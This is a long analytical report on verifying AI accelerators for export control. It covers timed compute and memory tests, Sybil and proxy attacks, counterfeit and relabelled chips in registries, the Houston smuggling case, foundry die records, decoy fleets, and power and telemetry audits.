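**Memory residency** tests whether data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier loads a large block of random data, then sends a fresh number at an unpredictable time. The GPU must return a hash that depends on the number and on data scattered through the block. If the owner has moved the block to the server's main memory, the data has to cross a slower link, which added more than 350 milliseconds for a 60 GB block on an H100. The delay was still clear in tests of remote execution.

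For tests that run continuously, the verifier sets a minimum rate λ_min in rounds per second and measures the average round time *T̄*. It accepts the GPU if

*T̄* ≤ 1/λ_min

With a minimum of two rounds per second, for example, the average time per round must be half a second or less. Solving times for hash puzzles vary by chance, so a GPU working at exactly the minimum rate would fail this rule nearly half the time. Monfared and colleagues therefore also give a statistical version. With 20 puzzles and a 5% false-alarm rate, it allows an average 39% above the basic limit. A GPU working at half the minimum rate would then pass about 7% of the time. With 100 puzzles, the allowance falls to 17%, and the same GPU would almost never pass.

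The team also ran each test for ten minutes alongside a language model. The three tests that calculate continuously used noticeably more power and compete with the model for the GPU's circuits. The memory test, which ran at random moments over two-minute intervals, had almost no effect on power use or the model's speed. But its memory block filled three-quarters of the H100's 80 GB, and a model large enough to need that space would slow down significantly.

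Monfared and colleagues offer these tests as indicators rather than proofs. They have not set limits for particular hardware or measured how often the tests would reject an honest owner or accept a dishonest one. They also want to detect hidden work on a GPU, not track chips, so they treat a slow answer as a sign of hidden work. On the T4, a larger language model delayed the hash puzzles more than a smaller one did. A tracking test would have to pause any other work on the chip first, because a busy chip would otherwise look like a weak one.

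### Two tests for an H200

Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations, because each of the *n*² entries in the result is a sum of *n* products. For *n* = 16,384, that is about 8.8 trillion operations.

Nvidia gives the H200's speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations per second). That figure assumes the chip can skip half the entries because they are zero. For full matrices the limit is about 990 teraflops, so 800 is a reasonable working assumption. At that speed, the multiplication takes 11 milliseconds.

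In the second test, the H200 reads all 141 GB of its memory. At 4.8 terabytes per second, this takes about 29 milliseconds. If the data were in the server's main memory, it would have to cross a link that Nvidia rates at 128 GB per second. That figure counts both directions, so only 64 GB per second could flow into the GPU, and the same read would take 2.2 seconds.

| Task | Full H200 | With a part missing or unused |
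|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 16,384-square matrices | 11 ms | 131 ms without the tensor cores, at 67 teraflops |
| Read 141 GB | 29 ms | At least 157 ms from neighbouring GPUs' memory, or 2.2 s from the server's |

A verifier needs both tests to check the whole accelerator. The matrices and their product take up less than 2 GB, so the multiplication could succeed with most of the memory disabled. The memory test, in turn, needs little arithmetic.

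Short tasks also suit location checks, because the same percentage variation in running time hides less distance. A 1% variation could hide 2,900 kilometres in Tee and Happel's 2.9-second fingerprint, but only 11 kilometres in an 11-millisecond multiplication. The 8% average variation that researchers found among GPUs of the same model would hide 88 kilometres in that multiplication.

An owner with faster software could hide a greater distance. Code that reached the H200's theoretical limit would finish in 8.9 milliseconds, and the owner could use the 2.1 milliseconds saved to hide 210 kilometres. Strassen's method, known since 1969, multiplies matrices in blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, which could save up to another millisecond or so. Ivanov and colleagues wanted the fastest possible test code for this reason. For export control, though, errors of a few hundred kilometres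 may be acceptable.

### Checking the product cheaply

A verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Let *A* and *B* be the two matrices and *C* the product that the device returns. The verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The two sides always match if *C* is correct, and differ with probability at least one half if any entry in *C* is wrong. After *k* rounds with new random columns, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 2^*k*.

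Each round multiplies a matrix by a single column three times. For *n* = 16,384, this takes about 1.6 billion operations, roughly 1/5,500 of the full multiplication. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which leave at most a 3% chance of error. Twenty rounds reduce that to less than one in a million and take under 0.4% of the operations in the full multiplication.

The device must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. Otherwise the owner could calculate *A*(*Br*) with little computation and make up a matrix that gives the right answer for that one column. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes the claimed product before drawing the secret column. In a chip test, the device could sign a hash of *C* by the deadline and send *C* itself afterwards. A 16-bit product takes up 537 MB and would take about 0.4 seconds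 to send over a 10-gigabit connection, but that time wouldn't count towards the deadline.

For a million chips, these products would total 537 terabytes. The verifier could avoid most of this traffic by having each device sign a hash built from separate hashes of every row. The verifier would then request ten random rows and recalculate them. If a device had skipped half the rows to save time, checking ten would catch it with 99.9% probability.

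GPUs round numbers as they calculate, so the two results being compared may differ slightly even when the device has done the work as asked. Monfared and colleagues suggest either allowing a small error or using exact modular arithmetic. If the allowed error is too large, the owner could cheat by using 8-bit numbers, which an H200 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A test with 8-bit integers would avoid rounding errors, since the tensor cores can multiply and add these exactly.

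### One chip answering for many identities

Suppose an owner has eight security chips, each with its own registered identity, but only one accelerator. If the verifier tests the identities one at a time, the accelerator can do each task in turn and the matching security chip can sign the result.

One machine posing as many is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that a single machine can present any number of identities to a verifier that does not test them simultaneously, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.

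Challenging all eight identities simultaneously prevents one H200 from answering for all of them in time. If each identity gets a different seed, the chip would need 88 milliseconds to multiply all eight pairs of matrices. A landmark in Singapore that allows 11 milliseconds for the task and 5 for the journey would receive only one answer by the deadline.

The deadline must be shorter than the time for two tasks, which is 22 milliseconds here. If it were longer, an owner with an accelerator close to the landmark could use the spare travel time to answer for a second identity. A chain of 20 multiplications would leave a much wider margin, because a second identity would add 220 milliseconds. But a 1% variation in the duration of the longer task could hide 220 kilometres of distance. The verifier could therefore use a short task to limit the distance and a long one to count the chips.

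The verifier also has to challenge enough identities at once. Suppose a company registers 1,000 accelerators, then moves 400 abroad but leaves all 1,000 security chips behind. The remaining 600 accelerators can answer up to 600 simultaneous challenges, so the verifier would need to test at least 601 identities together to detect that any accelerators are missing. If neighbouring companies could lend each other accelerators, the verifier would have to challenge all of their identities together.

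Memory tests need less coordination. Douceur notes that a machine can reuse its processor after each test, but stored data keeps taking up space. A verifier could give every identity its own 141 GB block and check the blocks at different times, since an H200 has room for only one. But the accelerator would then have no memory left for useful work. Douceur suggests using valuable data as the test block, encrypted differently for each machine. That might suit a backup service, but an accelerator needs its memory for the model it is running.

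### Passing the task to another accelerator

Simultaneous challenges can show that there are as many accelerators as identities, but not that they are the registered ones. An owner could send a registered package to China, leave its security chip in Malaysia and connect that chip to an unregistered accelerator nearby. That accelerator would do the task, and the security chip would sign the answer.

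The owner has to provide another accelerator for each one it moves, so this swap adds no computing power overall. It could still be worthwhile if export controls don't cover the replacement model, or if the owner rents the replacement just for the test. Unannounced tests make renting more expensive, because the replacement has to be ready all the time.

The deadline is unlikely to expose the swap, which Ivanov and colleagues call a proxy attack, because a message can cross a data centre in microseconds, far less than the normal variation in an 11-millisecond task. For several GPUs in one server, they suggest testing them in order, starting with the fastest, and keeping each one under the verifier's control while testing the next. For a GPU elsewhere, they suggest a timing margin smaller than the network delay. But the 2.3-millisecond margin in their experiment would, in principle, leave time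 to get the answer from an equally fast A100 up to 230 kilometres away.

Monfared and colleagues accept that their rounding-error check would not expose the swap if both GPUs were the same model. This limitation may be reasonable for detecting computing activity, but it is unacceptable for a registry that has to locate a particular chip.

A simpler remedy for an on-site inspector is to disconnect the server from the network and challenge all eight accelerators at once. A remote verifier cannot do this, so it needs the key and the calculation to be linked inside the die. Nvidia's attestation report does not provide this link, because it covers the state of the firmware and not the result of a calculation.

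Nvidia would need firmware that sends the seed straight to the tensor cores, collects the hash of their result and signs it. The firmware would also have to stop other programs from writing to the memory that holds the result. Otherwise the owner could copy in an answer from another GPU and have the registered die sign it. For a B200, the task should be large enough to need both dies, so that a valid answer shows neither is missing.

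Confidential computing already offers a weaker tie. It sets up an encrypted channel between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the server, using keys the two agree on for each session. A verifier could run its own program in the virtual machine, send the GPU a task and accept only a result that arrived through this channel. But the virtual machine holds the session keys, and Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises it undermines the GPU's protection too. Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost attacks on these systems, and a server's owner has plenty of time to try them.

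A tie inside the die would also make sampling useful again. If 400 of 1,000 registered dies are missing and no other chip can respond in their place, six random challenges have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing die. Without the tie, the verifier needs 601 simultaneous challenges, because the 600 remaining dies can respond for the missing ones. But if someone extracts the key, the performance test again shows only that some fast accelerator is nearby.

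### False alarms and lost computing time

With SAGE's limit, about 0.5% of honest runs would fail. A registry that tested a million accelerators a day would get 5,000 false alarms daily. Repeating each failed test would reduce these to 25 if the failures were random. The repeat would hardly help an owner who was using a single chip to answer for eight identities.

A chip that fails because it is hot or naturally slow would probably fail again. The verifier could measure each chip's speed at registration and set its deadline accordingly. Only the location test needs a tight limit, so the verifier could also allow 20% extra time when counting chips. That would spare most slow chips but still fail a chip answering for two identities, which takes twice as long as an equally fast chip answering for one.

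The calculation itself, one 11-millisecond multiplication an hour, takes up about 0.0003% of an accelerator's time. Testing could take up much more time in a large training run, where thousands of accelerators work in step and wait for the slowest. If the verifier tested 16,384 of them separately every hour, it could interrupt the run once for each, for a total of three minutes, or 5% of the hour. Testing them all at the same time would interrupt the run once, for 11 milliseconds plus the time needed to pause and restart.

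Testing the whole memory is more disruptive. The H200 must first move its work to the server and load the test data, which takes at least 2.2 seconds with both directions of the link in use. Moving the work back afterwards takes another 2.2 seconds. An hourly test would take up about 0.12% of the accelerator's time, and a server with eight H200s would need 1.1 terabytes of spare space for the displaced work. A smaller block of test data would reduce the time and space needed, but an accelerator with some of its memory missing could then pass.

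### Faster chips

Douceur also proved that a machine with n times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can pass for n machines, even when all of them are tested at once. New accelerators make this a practical problem. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, now in full production, is much faster than the H200. The comparison below uses speeds for full matrices and takes the H200's 8-bit speed from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

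| Resource | H200 | Rubin | H200s that one Rubin could match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 990 teraflops | 4,000 teraflops | 4 |
| 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 1,979 teraflops | 17,500 teraflops | 8 |
| Memory speed | 4.8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 4 |
| Memory size | 141 GB | 288 GB | 2 |

Memory size is a better limit than a shorter deadline, which genuine H200s could not meet. A Rubin has room for only two H200-sized test blocks, so if the verifier required every identity to hold its own full block during the arithmetic test, a Rubin could replace only two H200s instead of four or eight.

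If the Rubin is registered too, the verifier can challenge it at the same time with a task that uses its full capacity, so it has none left to answer for other identities. This does not work if the Rubin is unregistered. Tying the identity to the hardware inside the die works in both cases, because a Rubin then cannot sign as an H200, however fast it is.

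## Counterfeit and relabelled accelerators in a registry

A performance test compares a device with the model on record, so it is only as useful as the record is accurate. If a registry lists an H200 as a gaming card, it can pass every test meant for a gaming card. Disguised parts are one cause of such errors. Sellers usually disguise parts to cheat buyers, but smugglers also do it to hide chips.

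### How people disguise a chip

A counterfeit is a part that someone passes off as a different product. The crudest counterfeits, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, have no working electronics.

Remarking changes the name or number printed on a part. Cross-flashing loads another model's firmware, so that software reports the wrong model. In 2018, TechPowerUp added a warning for fakes to GPU-Z, its free program for identifying graphics cards, because sellers had used cross-flashing to pass off so many old Nvidia cards as newer ones. A mismatch can also arise without fraud, as when a repairer moved an RTX 4080 Super's processor to an ordinary RTX 4080 board.

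Recycled chips are used chips that are resold, often as new. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, warn that recycled chips perform worse and wear out sooner. The Chinese workshops that salvage GPUs from dead boards are a documented example, though their customers may know what they are buying. Raj and colleagues also describe overproduction, in which a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) makes more than the customer ordered and sells the extras. Their analysis covers chips in general.

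### Three errors in a registry

| Error | Typical cause | Does it hide computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| An entry with no real chip behind it | A dummy, an invented number, or a scrapped chip that is still on the list | Only if it covers for a chip that has gone elsewhere |
| An entry for the wrong model | Remarking or cross-flashing | Yes, if the chip is better than its entry, or if it stands in for a better one |
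| A real chip with no entry | Smuggling, overproduction, or a false report that the chip was scrapped | Yes, all of the chip's power |

When a buyer pays for an H200 and unknowingly receives a gaming card, the buyer loses money and the registry overstates the buyer's computing power, but nobody gains a secret accelerator. A buyer who takes part in the fraud can use the gaming card to stand in for a real H200 that has gone abroad. Registering an H200 as a gaming card can hide computing power in a building that inspectors visit regularly.

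These errors can also cancel out. Let *R* be the computing power in the registry, measured in H200s. If *E* is the power of entries with no chip behind them, *O* the amount by which other entries overstate their chips, *S* the amount by which entries understate them, and *M* the power of chips with no entry, the true total is

*R* − *E* − *O* + *S* + *M*

Suppose a company registers 1,000 H200s, 100 of which do not exist, and runs 100 unregistered H200s in another country. The registry's total is correct, but 100 accelerators are hidden. Officials therefore have to match entries to individual chips as well as compare totals.

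### The Houston relabelling case

Prosecutors in Houston, Texas, describe a scheme to make Nvidia accelerators look like unimportant parts. According to the Department of Justice's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. With others, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty, according to a March 2026 report in The Wire China.

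Gong allegedly hired the people who changed the labels. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS agent, describes how they relabelled baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each, in a New Jersey warehouse. They covered the barcodes and Nvidia's name with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that investigators believe is made up. New labels on the boxes carried false serial numbers and described the contents as an "Adapter Group". Export filings repeated that description, claimed that the goods needed no licence and gave a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination.

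On 29 April 2025 a member of the workers' group chat reported finishing 60 units, apparently baseboards. Six months earlier, according to The Wire China, Hsu had paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, so a day's work with stickers may have disguised millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Relabelling also confused people who had the goods in front of them. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the affidavit against Yuan, records that BIS detained equipment worth about $30 million, including 23 baseboards whose model agents could not determine because the labels had been altered. The smugglers' paperwork suggests that these were A100s, since it listed 43 A100 modules, 23 more than the 20 A100 baseboards agents had identified. Yuan allegedly thought that fake labels could look suspicious. For a separate shipment, an employee removed the Nvidia labels without replacing them.

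A relabelled H100 keeps its identity key, so attestation would have identified it, but a customs officer has no reason to power on the contents of a box labelled "adapters". A tip led investigators to the New Jersey goods, and an undercover agent then watched two workers change the labels.

The Super Micro defendants allegedly passed off worthless boxes as servers. The relabellers in New Jersey instead disguised valuable boards as adapters, a method that gets a chip across a border but leaves nothing in its place. If a registry had listed these accelerators at a buyer's address in the United States, a request to return a few of them would have revealed that they were gone. The smugglers would have needed dummies or some other substitute to pass that check.

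No jury has yet heard the charges against Gong and Yuan. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House papers on relaxing restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge then withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the relabelling as an allegation.

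### Finding the wrong model

The signature check on a GPU's firmware may not stop cross-flashing, which means loading another model's firmware onto the GPU, because that firmware also carries a genuine Nvidia signature. The die must also check that the firmware is meant for it.

Identity certificates are better evidence of a chip's model than the name printed on it. One certificate in the H100's chain is specific to the model, and loading different firmware does not change it. A registry that accepted only keys with the right model certificate would reject a gaming card relabelled as an H100.

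Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The H100 and H200 use the same die design with different memory, so a certificate that covered only the design would apply to both. A test of matrix arithmetic would not distinguish them either, but a test that required the device to hold 141 GB of data would, because a standard H100 has only 80 GB. Other tests of model class use rounding errors or maps of memory latency.

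Performance tests are much worse at detecting a chip that is more powerful than the model listed in its registry entry. They show only that a chip can reach a minimum performance, and an H200 can easily run slowly enough to resemble a gaming card. An inspector who suspects this would have to open the server and examine the hardware, or ask the manufacturer which model the die's identity belongs to.

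### One identity in two places

A registry entry with no corresponding chip fails when the verifier requests a signature, unless another device signs for it. The registry should therefore refuse to list the same public key twice and should compare the results of location checks.

Suppose one landmark places an identity within *r*₁ kilometres, and a second landmark, *D* kilometres from the first, later places it within *r*₂. A single chip must have travelled at least

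*D* − *r*₁ − *r*₂

kilometres between the two answers. If an identity answers from within 100 kilometres of Singapore and an hour later from within 100 kilometres of Frankfurt, the chip would have had to cover about 10,000 kilometres. A passenger jet needs around 11 hours for that, so two devices must be using the same identity.

This check is good at catching a counterfeiter who sells copies to several honest buyers, since each buyer will register the device and let it respond. It is poor at catching an owner who wants to hide a chip, because that owner would let one copy respond and keep the other from responding, just as a government with two tanks under one number would try to keep inspectors away from the second.

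Finding a duplicate does not show which device is genuine. If someone has copied only the serial number, attestation should identify the genuine device. If they have copied the key as well, the verifier has to examine both devices or use a physical fingerprint. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarises a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, who proposes adding a "liveness" test. Repeated measurements of a real chip vary a little and drift over time, so a fingerprint that never changes is probably a recording. However, an owner could add random noise to a recording, so the test would have to distinguish real drift from an imitation.

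### The foundry's record of every die

A chip missing from the registry is never sent a challenge, so it cannot fail one. Officials can look for such chips through inspections or by comparing the registry with a list of every chip that exists. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's accelerators, probably already has such a list.

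The list would consist of electronic chip identifiers (ECIDs). A foundry writes this number into one-time fuses while testing the wafer, the disc of silicon on which it makes many dies. An ECID usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test contacts on the circuit board without opening the package. An attacker could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding tiny circuits with specialised equipment.

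If the dies on the 23 unidentified baseboards in New Jersey have ECIDs and the test contacts were accessible, agents could have read the ECIDs and asked TSMC and Nvidia which products they belonged to.

The blogger's main worry is that somebody will alter the record. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's manufacturing secrets, and an insider with similar access might delete evidence of diverted chips. The proposed safeguard is a Merkle tree. TSMC would hash each entry, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remained, and publish only that final hash. Changing an entry later would produce a different final hash, so an inspector with access to the record could detect the change.

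TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was in the record without revealing the rest. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so proving that one chip is among a million takes only about 20 hashes. If TSMC sorted the entries, it could prove that a number was absent by showing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between.

The commitment would cost very little, and it is more valuable if TSMC publishes it before any dispute begins. But it only preserves what the record contained at the time and cannot show that the record was complete. The blogger also infers from industry practice that TSMC keeps such a record, although the post's title presents this as certain.

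An ECID is also just a number, so anyone who reads it can copy it into a false registration. Raj and colleagues point out that a malicious testing facility could steal chip IDs. To connect the foundry's record to attestation, Nvidia would have to list each die's ECID with the public half of that die's identity key. It would also have to record which dies went into which package, since a B200 contains two.

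### Dies that never became accelerators

The foundry writes ECIDs before packaging, so its record includes dies that nobody ever sold. If *M* is the number of dies made, *A* the number in finished accelerators, *F* the number rejected or broken and *W* the number still in stock, then

*M* − *A* − *F* − *W*

should be zero. Any remainder is missing. The number that is hardest to check is *F*, because large dies often have defects and officials may have only the manufacturers' word for what happened to the rejects.

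A rejected die may still work. One with only 120 of the H200's 132 streaming multiprocessors would fall short of the specification but could offer about 91% of the arithmetic. If a foundry made a million dies and rejected 300,000, and 5% of the rejects were in this condition, those 15,000 dies would provide about as much arithmetic as 13,600 H200s. If somebody diverted them, the equation would still balance, because the record would count them as scrap.

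Auditors could ask to see rejected dies or witness their destruction. They could also check supplies of what else goes into an accelerator. Each H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC buys or receives from other companies, and advanced packaging to join them to the die. Someone with 15,000 diverted dies would need about 90,000 stacks to complete them. Memory makers' sales records would therefore give auditors a second count that does not depend on the foundry's honesty, though a small operation might get by with used memory from dead accelerators.

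Sharing the data would also be difficult, because the full record would reveal how many chips TSMC makes for each customer and how many fail, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep secret. The blogger suggests showing entries only to inspectors with security clearance. That might satisfy American officials looking for smuggled chips, but a treaty partner would want its own inspectors to have access. Accelerators from other foundries would need their own records.

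Even a perfect record shows only which chips left the factory, so officials also need to know who received each one to find out where it went. The blogger cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the chip's ECID when it passes the chip on. If a chip disappears, the last signature shows who had it.

### Retiring an identity

A registry also has to record when a chip is scrapped. If a scrapped accelerator stays listed as active, its owner has a spare identity. The owner could put the scrapped chip's serial number on a smuggled chip of the same model, and an inspector who only read labels would find a valid entry. If the part that holds the scrapped chip's key survived, the spare identity could also pass attestation.

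When an accelerator leaves service, the registry should mark its entry as retired and keep it permanently, because if the entry were deleted, the registry could accept the same identity again as new. Any later response using that identity would raise an alarm, as would an attempt to register it under another owner.

The reason for retirement affects how officials should count the chip:

| What happened | What the registry should record | Could the chip still compute in secret? |
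|---|---|---|
| Someone trusted saw the die destroyed | Destroyed | No |
| The owner reports it as scrapped, without evidence | Retired, whereabouts unconfirmed | Yes |
| The owner returned it to the manufacturer | In the manufacturer's hands, until it is repaired, resold or destroyed | Yes |
| Someone stole it | Stolen, with an alert if it reappears | Yes |

If a company retires 300 accelerators, with evidence of destruction for 200 of them, officials should treat the other 100 as possibly still running.

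A returned chip can easily end up with two registry entries if the manufacturer repairs it and sells it to another customer while the first customer's entry stays active. To prevent this, the manufacturer should confirm the return, and the registry should transfer the chip's existing identity to the next owner.

Inspectors could identify stolen chips by reading the ECIDs in a shipment and comparing them with a list of those reported missing. But an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler could report them stolen to explain their absence. Requiring a police report would make a false claim riskier, and repeated reports from one owner should prompt an inspection.

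Retirement would be more effective if it also stopped the chip from working. Raj and colleagues designed a security engine that can hold a chip's other circuits in reset at start-up and check an online database of chip identities and their authorisation status. A manufacturer could in principle use this design to stop a retired accelerator from starting. Existing accelerators would need new hardware for this, and an error in the database could shut down an honest owner's chips.

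## Working chips kept as decoys

A registry free of all these errors can still mislead officials if the owner runs unregistered accelerators elsewhere. The registered chips are then working decoys. They pass attestation, fingerprint checks and timed tests because they are genuine, so further tests on them cannot expose the scheme.

Decoys give the owner a cover story, though they don't free any registered chips for secret work. A company with 10,000 registered accelerators has an obvious reason to hire GPU engineers, buy spare parts and lease fast network lines, and it can use some of these resources at a second site. To test the cover story, a verifier has to find out what the registered chips are being used for.

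### Records that should agree

A busy data centre leaves traces in several sets of records. Its accelerators show high utilisation, meaning they spend much of their time calculating. They draw electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the cooling system removes. Customers send data in, take results out and pay for the time, and staff replace failed parts. The table shows what a verifier might find at a cloud company that claims to rent out its whole fleet.

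| Record | Idle or boxed fleet | Decoys doing pointless work | Decoys rented to real customers | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Near zero | High | Normal | Often nobody, because the owner's computers report it |
| Electricity | Low | High | Normal | The power company |
| Cooling | Low | High | Normal | The landlord, if the company rents its space |
| Network traffic | Almost none | Low, unless the owner generates some | Normal | The network carrier |
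| Customers and revenue | None | None, or payments from friendly companies | Normal | Customers, banks and tax authorities |
| Staff | Few | Enough to keep the machines running | Normal | The employees themselves |

Records held by outsiders are better evidence than the owner's logs, because the owner can edit its own logs but would need help to change the power company's bills. Decoys that do pointless work leave gaps in traffic and revenue. These gaps are weak evidence on their own, because a company that trains its own models may also have no outside customers. If the owner rents out the decoys, there is no gap, because the traffic and revenue are real.

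Records that cover many months also make it harder to fill a building with chips just for an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then shipped the GPUs onward. Such a site's electricity bills would drop soon after the auditors left.

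### What electricity can show

Suppose an accelerator draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts under load. These are assumed values for a chip like the H100, and they leave out the rest of the server. If *N* accelerators are switched on and spend a share *u* of their time under load, their average power in watts is

*P* = *N* × (100 + 600*u*)

Ten thousand working chips kept as decoys draw 1 megawatt when idle and 7 megawatts under full load, while dummies with no electronics would draw nothing. An owner who left the chips idle but claimed they were always busy would have to explain why they drew 6 megawatts less than expected.

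With real chips, however, passing this check costs little. An extra 6 megawatts for a year is 52,560 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. If cooling added 30%, the total would be about $5.5 million.

The chips cost far more than running them on pointless work. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 per chip, so 10,000 would cost about $340 million. A year of pointless work would add less than 2% to that.

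The owner could recover the cost of the electricity by renting out the decoys. The extra power costs about 5 cents per accelerator-hour, excluding cooling, so any rent above that would cover it. The surplus could help pay for the hidden fleet.

A verifier also cannot work out the number of chips from a single power reading, because the reading depends on how hard they are working too. Ten thousand accelerators under load half the time draw 4 megawatts, and so do 9,600 under load about 53% of the time. An owner could therefore remove 400 chips and make up the difference by giving the rest slightly more work or by running electric heaters, so a verifier should combine the reading with attestation from the chips.

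Comparing a building's power draw with its chips' utilisation data can reveal hidden chips. Suppose 10,000 registered chips sit idle while 5,000 hidden ones run at full load in the same building. Together they draw 4.5 megawatts, which would look like the registered chips running at 58% utilisation. But if reliable utilisation data showed that the registered chips were idle, they should draw only 1 megawatt. The owner would then have to explain the other 3.5. Moving the hidden chips to another building would remove the discrepancy.

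Electricity is most useful as a check when the mismatch is very large. In the Super Micro case, according to Grunewald, the Bangkok firm OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An exporter could have made this comparison before shipping, without visiting Thailand.

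### Comparing computing sold with chips owned

Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits to enforce possible limits on sales to certain cloud customers, but auditors can also use the same figures to check whether a fleet is really in use.

The audits measure computing in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic. For example, 10,000 H200s with a peak speed of 990 teraflops, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform

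10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Counting accelerator-hours is simpler for decoys. The same fleet can supply at most 21.6 million hours in 90 days. If the owner bills customers for only 2 million, more than 90% of the capacity went unsold. If the owner bills for 30 million, at least 8.4 million hours came from chips outside the declared fleet, equivalent to about 3,900 accelerators running continuously. An audit could expose hidden chips if the owner sold their time through the same accounts, but a careful owner would sell it through another company.

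The proposal makes measuring utilisation optional. A provider that cannot measure it could multiply the billed hours by a default rate or estimate the work from power consumption. A default rate may be good enough for a sales limit, but it is useless for finding idle chips, because the total would be the same whether or not the customer used them. Bills can also hide idle chips, since a friendly company could pay for hours it never uses and get the money back by another route.

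Auditors would therefore have to look at the customers too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use of computing with business registers and financial statements. Auditors might, for instance, question unusually heavy use by a biological research laboratory. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose line of business would explain the demand. They rate the provisioning audits as medium, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

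### Nvidia's fleet telemetry

Nvidia already collects some of the data that a verifier would want. Its Fleet Intelligence service was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia has also described it as a way to monitor power, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the links between GPUs.

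This telemetry, a stream of measurements sent over the network, could show within hours that a fleet had gone idle. The service now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

The value of the measurements as evidence depends on who controls the software that sends them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, customers install an open-source program on their own machines. Anyone can inspect the code, but a dishonest owner might run an altered version that reports false utilisation. Attestation can confirm a GPU's identity and firmware, but it does not confirm the utilisation figures. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* adds that the service offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It therefore accepts telemetry from H100s and H200s without that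 check, although the H100 can sign attestations.

The service will not cover every chip even if it is compulsory. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains that the service displays the machines whose GPUs the customer has enrolled. A neocloud could enrol its decoys and leave out its smuggled chips, and the display would show a fleet that looked complete, healthy and busy. A verifier could catch a missing registered chip by comparing the enrolled GPUs with sales records, but could not catch a chip from an undisclosed seller this way.

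### Sensors and interviews under a treaty

Governments that suspected each other of secret AI development would want evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's software. Baker and colleagues consider how to verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They propose network taps, which would copy the data passing between accelerators, and physically secured sensors, which would measure quantities such as power. Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared work to see whether it produced the claimed results. They could also check that the declared jobs added up to the total implied by the sensor readings.

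Scher and Thiergart call a similar approach compute accounting. The owner records what its chips have done, and the verifier checks enough of the record to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million, the unexplained 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month.

Such accounting could expose secret work on a fleet that its owner described as idle. If the known chips were working decoys, it would only confirm, correctly, that they had done harmless work. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task.

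The technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues list predicting a given job's power draw as an open problem. They expect that states could get around both the chips' own security features and the external devices until research progresses substantially. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what a chip is doing from power readings alone if a state were trying to disguise the work.

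People may be an easier source. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology, but these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. This gives an evader a reason to prefer working decoys to dummies. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people at the staged warehouses, whereas the staff of a working decoy fleet can do ordinary jobs without knowing that other chips exist. Interviewers would need to reach finance staff, shippers or someone at the hidden site.

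### The dispute over Megaspeed's chips

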